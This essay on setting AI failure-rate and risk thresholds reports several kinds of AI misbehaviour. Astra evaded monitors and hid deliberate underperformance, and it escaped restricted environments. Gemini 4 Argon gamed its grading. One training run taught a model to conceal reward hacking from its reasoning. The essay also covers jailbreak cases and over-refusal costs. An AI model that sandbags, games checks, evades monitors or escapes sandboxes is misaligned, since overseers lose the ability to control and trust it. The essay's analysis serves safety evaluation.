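OpenAI's most realistic test used 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

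Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Neither model received a grade 4, which would mean that the action was part of a broader harmful plan. With none in 54,218 tasks, the true rate of grade 4 actions could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55 a day if agents did a million such tasks a day.

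OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could come from missed failures. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, the two models' true rates would be equal only if it caught just 42% of Astra's. In most of OpenAI's tests where a monitor saw everything the model did, detection did not fall that much. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a programming test and hide it, one of the monitors OpenAI uses in practice caught only 2.1% of cases.

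The halved failure rate has to be weighed against what Astra can do when it fails. Irregular's results suggest that Astra is about 2.5 times as likely as Sol to succeed in an attack. Astra also broke out of restricted software environments on 10 of 22 targets in an internal test, while Sol did so on 1. If q, the chance that a failure leads to severe harm, rose by a factor of 2.5 to 10, then halving p, the failure rate, would leave the overall risk somewhere between slightly higher and nearly five times as high. If the honeypot result is the better guide to how p changed, the overall risk fell a great deal. These ratios are crude stand-ins for the change in q, but the conclusion clearly depends heavily on which failure rate is used for p.

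### When an 8.5% failure rate could be acceptable

OpenAI's main published figure on deliberate misuse is the refusal rate in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so their failure rates were 8.5% and 41%.

These rates are for difficult, hostile prompts, not ordinary use. They probably come from a fixed set of jailbreaks described in the system card. Other AI models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in training. It tested the models without the filters that protect its public products.

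Taken alone, 8.5% is far too high for a model with Astra's abilities. At that rate, someone who makes 34 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success can also be more useful to an attacker when the model is rated Critical. OpenAI says it worries less about one dangerous answer in biology because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps. That argument is much weaker for a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack given only a general goal.

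Whether 8.5% is acceptable as one layer among several depends on the other layers. As an invented example, suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get dangerous help, one success in 1,000 leads to severe harm, and the risk limit is 0.01 severe incidents a year:

| Protection | Attempts that succeed | Expected severe incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | 8.5% | 0.85 |
| Refusals, and filters that stop 90% of the rest | 0.85% | 0.085 |
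| Refusals, and filters that stop 99% of the rest | 0.085% | 0.0085 |

Only the last row meets the limit. The filters need to stop at least 98.8% of the dangerous answers Astra gives, including those it gives because a request is cleverly disguised. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that they are less likely to fail together. Encouragingly, four private companies that tested the whole system found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked their attempts. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI then acted to block them. It expects that some widely usable jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

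Account restrictions help by limiting the number of attempts. If OpenAI blocks an account after five attempts, its owner has about a 36% chance of getting past the refusals before the block. A determined attacker will open more accounts, but each one takes time to set up and may reveal a pattern. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky.

Limits on access work less directly. OpenAI reserves Astra's most advanced cybersecurity help for vetted defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Because defenders can get help there, OpenAI can make the public version refuse much more, although the programme does not reduce the number of outsiders who try to jailbreak that version. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

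For vetted users, then, refusals give little protection against this kind of request, and safety depends on the vetting. If the programme had 10,000 members and 1 in 1,000 was malicious or had lost control of their account, ten attackers would have access, so the acceptable failure rate for the vetting would have to be very low. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and continues to monitor them. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced hacking.

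### What the stricter safeguards cost

The most visible drawback of the safeguards is that they interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including long ones that seem unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users can sometimes review a paused task and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task stops.

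The trade-off is clearer in biology. On OpenAI's refusal tests, Sol handled 5.7% of severely dangerous requests unsafely and Astra only 0.2%, but Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from Sol's 1.1%. SecureBio, a non-profit, found the same pattern on different questions. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but also blocked 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

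If 1 in 10,000 biology requests were severely dangerous, OpenAI's rates would mean about 2,000 extra refusals of harmless requests for each extra dangerous request that Astra handled safely. If 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous answers this prevented would have led to thousands of deaths, preventing one such catastrophe would take about 20 million unnecessary refusals, which most people would consider worthwhile. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since OpenAI reports that Astra became both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests across its broader safety tests.

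In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models in training and evaluation added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the cost of similar monitoring for Astra's public release as significant. A developer pays for testing once per model, but the cost of monitoring grows with use. At that rate of 20%, a developer that spent $100 million a year running monitored models would spend about $20 million more to monitor them.

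The monitoring is also fairly slow for a model that can break into a well-defended operating system in twelve hours. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If staff could not rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they were supposed to stop the activity.

In November OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That makes the response faster, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or system gives the instruction.

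OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no amount. It moved safety research to the new secure systems first so that the pause would delay it less than other research.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI next proposed requiring evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

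A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during the developer's own tests. Writing it earlier would also force the developer to state its assumptions while it can still change the training.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. That difficulty is also a reason to demand a larger margin before training continues, since a developer that cannot predict what the next stage will produce cannot know how dangerous a failure during it would be. The proposal calls for stronger evidence but does not set a failure rate that the evidence must establish.

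### Shared thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed rules for the whole industry, in a post signed by the company and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before moving to the next. The limits could rise as confidence in safety improved. OpenAI wants shared rules because of the collective action problem that Anthropic also describes.

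Shared thresholds need a shared measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, and has published how its own models' scores have changed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower score. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation during training, before anyone has tested the model for dangerous skills. Their scores would be comparable only if they used the same text and divided it into tokens the same way.

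Perplexity does not show what a model can do with its knowledge. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and OpenAI's pauses in August concerned reinforcement learning. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss the change that made Astra Critical, so evaluators would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

OpenAI wants the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. Astra would have been a difficult case. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than Sol's, and that Astra was better at evading monitors when told to. The company released it anyway because it was more likely to respect restrictions in tests. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries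 over to new situations, but did not state the limit. The November proposal also leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check. Developers would need to decide in advance whether good behaviour in tests can make up for poor monitoring, since good behaviour is hard to confirm in a model that is hard to monitor.

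## Google DeepMind's capability levels and a shared scale for jailbreaks

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that can get around basic oversight may still be acceptable if Google judges it very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make that ability dangerous. The framework, currently at version 3.1 (April 2026), applies to models from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

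### Critical and tracked levels

Google's main capability thresholds are called critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if it had no safeguards. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google doesn't define "severe" or "significant" by a number of deaths or amount of damage.

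| Area | Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Tracked | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| The same weapons | Critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
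| Manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Level 2+ |
| Loss of control | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None specified |
| AI research, acceleration | Critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
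| AI research, automation | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow RAND's scale, except for level 2+, which Google devised. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google requires better security and more justification as a model reaches higher capability levels. A model below every level needs no further safeguards under the framework. At a tracked level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and at a critical level it also requires a safety case. The remaining risk must always be "acceptable", but Google doesn't define this as a failure rate or probability of harm. It does consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models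 and with what results. These are roughly the quantities in the formula for expected harm, but Google doesn't assign them numerical values.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The misuse levels are only partly proportionate, because each area has a single critical level. A model that barely reaches the cyber level gets the same recommended security as one that far exceeds it. The safety case for the stronger model should be harder to make, but only if Google holds the acceptable risk constant.

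Google also considers how much security measures would slow innovation. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it recommends a security level aimed at weaker thieves, partly because defenders could use automated tools to respond. This is risky if defenders respond slowly, since thieves could use the model immediately. For fully automated AI research, Google recommends security level 4 even though it would slow innovation, but says the whole industry has to adopt it.

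Google's framework includes exceptions even to these recommendations. Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It may also count weak safeguards on rival models as a reason its own release adds little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to tell the public when they rely on this marginal risk argument, but Google's framework contains no such promise.

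### Early warnings and the safety case

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that it doesn't discover a dangerous ability too late. Its early-warning evaluations test for the abilities an attacker would need. Evaluators give the model suitable tools and extra computing power because attackers may do the same. An alert means that a model could reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and Google responds with a plan that usually includes safeguards.

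Google can also respond by moving the alert threshold, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This may be reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it weakens the warning if the people who set the threshold are also under pressure to release the model. Google's buffer is more flexible than the fixed one Anthropic abandoned, so it is harder for outsiders to notice if Google's buffer shrinks.

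Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It reassesses a later version if that version has meaningfully greater abilities that could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. Boeing needed a rule like this when it made MCAS more powerful. However, Google first uses measures such as general benchmark scores to decide whether a full assessment is necessary, and these might not reveal a narrow new skill, for example in biology.

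The safety case must show how safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal body has to approve it before release. For misuse, Google requires this review only before a model is released outside the company. For AI research and loss of control, it also requires review before high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure, but not before further development. It is unclear whether Google would treat a test like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face as a high-risk use, which would need a review, or as ordinary development, which would not.

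The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying that body. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard but criticised the thin section on governance and the reliance on internal judgement. This matters more for Google than it would for a developer with numerical limits, because the strictness of a standard like "acceptable" depends almost entirely on who applies it.

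### What Google accepted as evidence for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the framework to a model from October 2026. The assessment covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and independent testers also examined the three misuse areas. For weapons, Google also considered whether Argon recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them, because a model that hides an ability would otherwise wrongly seem to be below a critical level.

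Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans were still involved. If that is right, Argon is below the automation level, which requires a model to do all of a team's work. The acceleration level is harder to judge because Google has not said how much faster progress must be to count as "substantially" faster. Anthropic chose a factor of two, which gave METR a specific figure to check.

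For these two levels, Google may rely on records of its own progress as well as tests. It reasons that nobody else will put much more effort into AI research than Google does, whereas attackers might put far more effort into misuse than its evaluators can. Company records are realistic evidence, but they come late because Google's acceleration level applies to a model that has already sped up progress. Without an early alert, Google might recognise the level only after crossing it.

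Google also tested whether Argon would sabotage the systems that monitor it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that it did not in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is encouraging evidence about Argon's tendencies, and Google needs such evidence if good behaviour is to make up for weak oversight. But if Google ran only 100 tests, finding no sabotage would still be consistent with sabotage in 3% of cases. The attempts to game grading show that Argon sometimes acts against its developers' intentions when there is a reward for it.

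### A penalty that hid the cheating

Google's most useful result for setting a pass mark came from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly.

With the penalty, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its actual solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

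If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how much the model hacked, the figures combine like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned hacks therefore roughly quadrupled. Suppose a developer had estimated the hacking rate from the wording alone, and the rate started at 1% and had to fall below 0.5%. The estimate would have fallen to 0.39%, which passes, while the true rate rose to 1.26%.

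Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The model in that run mentioned hacks about as often throughout training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models can learn to hack more during training anyway. We also can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in a leading model.

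Even so, the result shows a danger in tightening a pass mark. A stricter limit gives developers more reason to train against whatever the test measures, and a model can often improve its score more easily by hiding a failure than by avoiding it. A penalty like this one would also make the model look better while weakening the monitoring of its written reasoning, which Google lists among the safeguards it might add for a model that can evade basic oversight. Dragan and Popa gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

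Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, was unusually good at controlling, when asked, what its reasoning showed. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. Evaluators who tighten a limit on visible failures therefore need a second measure that the model has not been trained on, such as direct checks of its finished work.

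### Rating a jailbreak

Another weakness of counting failures is that it treats trivial and disastrous ones as equal. This became a practical problem in June 2026, soon after Anthropic released Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke the model and extracted information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether. The company and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the jailbreak was.

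In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. It compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

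Anthropic had published an earlier draft scale for cybersecurity when it restored access to Fable 5. It worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Quartz (2026) reported. The draft shows in more detail how such a score can be formed. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
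- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If attackers gain nothing, the jailbreak gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it. This is a sensible protection against a developer playing down a jailbreak of its own model, though the developer could still choose low scores at the start.

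Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. Attackers would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, attackers would gain nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. The capability gain score would be zero, which would make the jailbreak level 0 even if anyone could find and use the jailbreak.

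### Separate limits for grave and minor failures

With severity levels, evaluators can set a separate pass mark for each, as aircraft regulators do. Neither proposal goes that far, but an invented example shows the advantage. Suppose each level is ten times as harmful as the one below, and evaluators measure how often attacks on two models succeed at each level:

| Severity | Highest acceptable rate | Model A | Model B |
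|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| High | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Critical | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| All failures | No limit | About 5.6% | 1% |

Model B fails much less often overall, so a single pass mark of 2% would accept it and reject model A. But model B's critical failures are ten times the limit, and its expected harm is nearly six times model A's. The separate limits accept model A, the safer model, and would also make a figure like Astra's 8.5% failure rate on jailbreak tests more informative, because readers could see how many failures would have helped with a serious attack.

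Separate limits for minor and critical failures reduce the testing needed for minor failures only. Ruling out a 10% rate takes 29 trials without a failure, but testing the strict limit on critical failures takes as many trials as before. Evaluators also have to grade each failure correctly, because if they mistake even a few critical failures for minor ones, a model can pass every limit.

Anthropic already makes Fable 5's filters stricter for more dangerous requests. It intends them to block every request for help with ransomware, for instance, but to allow many lower-risk requests, such as scanning public systems. It still blocks a large share of those lower-risk requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, accepting that more requests would be wrongly blocked. This is a clear case of tightening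 the limit on grave failures as capability rises.

### What a severity score leaves out

The Log4Shell example shows a weakness in measuring a jailbreak's harm against existing tools. The score can fall to zero because defenders have fixed the problem or because attackers can get the same help from other models, and in the second case the danger remains and may have grown. If every developer's model becomes equally easy to jailbreak, each new jailbreak could get a low score while attacks become more common. Regulators could correct for this by also recording the absolute harm a jailbreak makes possible.

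Another problem is that adding the scores can give the same total to a widely known jailbreak that helps attackers a little and a secret one that helps them a great deal, although the first should be fixed quickly and the second kept secret. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting assessors raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough.

A score also describes one known jailbreak, not how many others exist or how often they succeed, so it cannot replace a failure rate. Someone must also report a jailbreak before it can be scored. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found. Anthropic opened a reporting programme alongside its draft scale, but the programme covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. The scale is also limited to cybersecurity, and its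 questions would need to change for biology, where one success could matter far more than how many kinds of target a technique works on.

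## Numerical risk limits and laws for AI

A severity scale grades a jailbreak after somebody has found it. Regulators of nuclear plants and dangerous cargo also set limits in advance on how often an accident of a given size may happen. Koessler and colleagues propose setting similar risk limits for AI first, then deriving capability thresholds and safeguards from them.

### Working backwards from a limit

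To get from a limit to a capability, analysts need a risk model, which maps the steps from what an AI system can do to the harm it might cause. As an invented example, suppose a government decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Analysts expect five groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

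0.0001 / 5 = 0.00002

or 0.002 percentage points. The capability threshold belongs at the level of biological skill where a model without safeguards would exceed that figure. If a new model would raise the chance by 0.2 percentage points, its safeguards have to cut the added risk a hundredfold. If there are fifty groups instead of five, they have to cut it a thousandfold.

In the early policies that Koessler and colleagues looked at in 2024, companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too loose. It can also make one too strict, since the people who would misuse a capability may have no access to it.

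The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its reactor safety targets on a limit on risk to the public. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit is about 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small at a single plant, so the commission uses stand-ins that engineers can calculate. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than about once in 100,000 years. If such a release killed 3% of the people within a mile, each of them would face a risk of 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the limit.

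For AI, the capability threshold would be the stand-in. But nobody can yet trace the path from a model's score on a biology test to an attack as confidently as engineers can trace the path from a failed pump to a damaged reactor core.

### Arguments for and against

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk limits is that they deal directly with harm to society, whereas a capability threshold can restrict a harmless ability or miss a dangerous one. A risk limit also commits a company before it knows how risky its model is. Once an expensive model is ready for release, the company has a strong motive to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because a limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, it does not go out of date when better ones appear, and developers gain by finding cheaper ways to meet it.

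However, a company that can't change the limit can still lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to split them among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with getting the material, and others how much it helps with growing, preparing and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but errors multiply. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of two, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

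Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that developers cannot foresee them all or answer for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already distinguish causing a harm from being responsible for it. Regulators would therefore have to specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues think a limit is most justified where one event could do large-scale harm and there is no other company between the developer and the user to hold accountable.

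The scope of a limit also affects how strict it should be. American regulators once set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. They later replaced these with a limit of 100 per million for all three together, which is about as strict overall. An AI developer could make a limit look strict by applying it to one narrow danger at a time. A limit that covers only harm within 12 months would also miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

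Because current risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to be the main trigger for decisions and risk limits only to inform them. A company that exceeded a risk limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests, but the model would not be blocked automatically. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, similarly describes capability thresholds as easier to measure than risk thresholds but a less direct measure of the final risk.

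This seems too cautious for clear cases, because a rough estimate can settle them. British nuclear regulators use two limits for a member of the public's risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, many industries require companies to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A risk estimated at 1 in 100 a year would exceed the upper limit even if the estimate were 50 times too high. A regulator could block a model in such cases and use judgement in the rest.

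### Frequency and deaths on one curve

A single limit of this kind does not distinguish between one accident that kills 1,000 people and 1,000 accidents that kill one each. British regulators deal with this by using curves that show how often accidents of each size may happen. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten and a typical limit is a straight line:

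F = C / Dᵃ

Here F is the highest acceptable frequency, D is the number of deaths, C sets how strict the line is overall, and the slope is −a.

A slope of −1 means proportional tightening, so an accident with ten times the deaths may happen a tenth as often. Anything steeper is stricter than proportional. The Dutch nuclear rule described earlier has a slope of −2. For example, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001 treated an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. The two slopes give these limits from that starting point:

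| Deaths in one accident | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 50 million years |

With a slope of −1, frequency times deaths is 0.01 in every row. With a slope of −2, it falls tenfold with each row.

The slope matters more for AI than for most industries because the possible death tolls cover a much wider range. A line with a slope of −1 permits the same number of deaths a year in each tenfold range of death tolls, C × ln 10, or about 0.023 in this example. It permits that many from accidents that kill 50 to 500 people, and the same again from accidents that kill 500 to 5,000. An industrial site might need two or three such ranges, but a line from 50 deaths to 5 billion covers eight and would permit about 0.18 deaths a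 year in total. With a slope of −2, nearly all the permitted deaths come from the smallest accidents, so extending the line hardly changes the total.

Existing risk limits don't show what limit to set for AI. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British regulators of dangerous cargo accepted a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident with 1,000 deaths, while Swiss regulators of fixed installations and tunnels considered a 1 in a billion chance unacceptable. The limits cover different activities, which may explain part of the gap, but with a thousandfold difference, AI regulators could find a precedent for almost any number.

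Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Shipping regulators instead weighed costs and benefits systematically. They used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because a company's revenue can leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery and does not subtract harm to outsiders.

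### Which risks are intolerable?

People also want to limit harms other than deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers severe harm to human rights, equality and the economy, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The first draft covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After workshops with outside experts, the team added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination by systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

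These harms need different kinds of limits. A company can compare the expected deaths from cyberattacks and biological weapons, but deaths and discrimination have no common unit. Discrimination is easier to regulate in one way, though. A biased hiring system makes thousands of decisions, so evaluators can measure its error rate directly instead of estimating the probability of an event that has never happened.

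Raman and colleagues recommend limits with "adequate margins of safety" to allow for errors in estimating risks and judging safeguards. They also want developers to compare each risk with a suitable baseline, so that "minimal" and "substantial" increases have a clear meaning. They accept that estimates for rare disasters may span a very broad range, but prefer setting "good, not perfect" limits now to waiting for better data. Setting limits now is sensible if the margin reflects the uncertainty. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a developer should stay at least a factor of ten below the limit. The margin should grow as models become more capable, unless evaluators get better at predicting what new models will do.

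In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) charge that the AI industry is loosening existing standards. Since the Cold War, engineers have judged nuclear and defence systems against risk limits that society broadly accepts. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague ones, and have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify looser limits. Their main concern is military uses of general-purpose models.

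The charge is strongest where a model directly controls something dangerous. If an AI system replaces conventional software in a weapon or a power station, a failure can cause the same accident as before, and there is no good reason to let it happen more often. The charge is harder to apply to a chatbot. Most failures on jailbreak tests would lead to no harm, so a model that fails 8.5% of them isn't causing accidents 8.5% of the time. But a developer that relies on this difference between test failures and accidents should have to estimate it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its standard is looser than aviation's or measures something else.

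### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how such limits should work. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

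| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| Risk limits should inform decisions to deploy a model | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
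| Capability thresholds should be based on risk limits | 0.54 |
| Current estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule based on risk limits | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts broadly supported Koessler and colleagues' proposal but only weakly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk limits. People from the private sector averaged −0.08 on that question, and everyone else averaged 0.70. Companies may know better how hard such a derivation is, or they may prefer thresholds that nobody can compare with an outside standard, but the survey does not show which. The experts were split on strict rules even though they agreed fairly strongly (1.23) that the lack of reliable estimates makes limits hard to set and apply, so many of them evidently did not think this difficulty ruled out a strict rule.

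The last question was how thresholds should change as AI systems become more capable. Schuett and colleagues present the answers only as a chart, which lists statements roughly in order of support. Standardised verification and more rigorous assessment rank highest, and the statement that risk limits should not change ranks last. The experts therefore seem to have most favoured stronger evidence.

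The low support for fixed risk limits does not show whether respondents favor or oppose stricter failure rates. If the risk limit stays the same while a model's failures become more harmful, the permitted failure rate has to fall. Someone who wants a stricter risk limit is asking for the failure rate to fall even faster. The survey's questions also assumed that thresholds are useful, and only about 113 people answered the last question.

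### Who may decide how much risk others bear

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set risk limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A developer earns the revenue from a model, while strangers bear much of the harm if someone uses it for an attack. Where no government has set a limit, companies set their own whenever they release a model, usually without stating how much risk they accept.

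Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are separate jobs. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to contribute to an attack, but their expertise gives them no special authority over whether a 1 in 10,000 chance a year is worth accepting. This answers the usual objection, raised by some of the participants in Schuett and colleagues' study, that officials and the public know less about AI than the companies do. Governments have conflicts of interest too, especially if they want the model for their armed forces or fear falling behind another country. These conflicts are a good reason for the mixed panels that the experts favoured, as long as the companies on them can't veto a limit.

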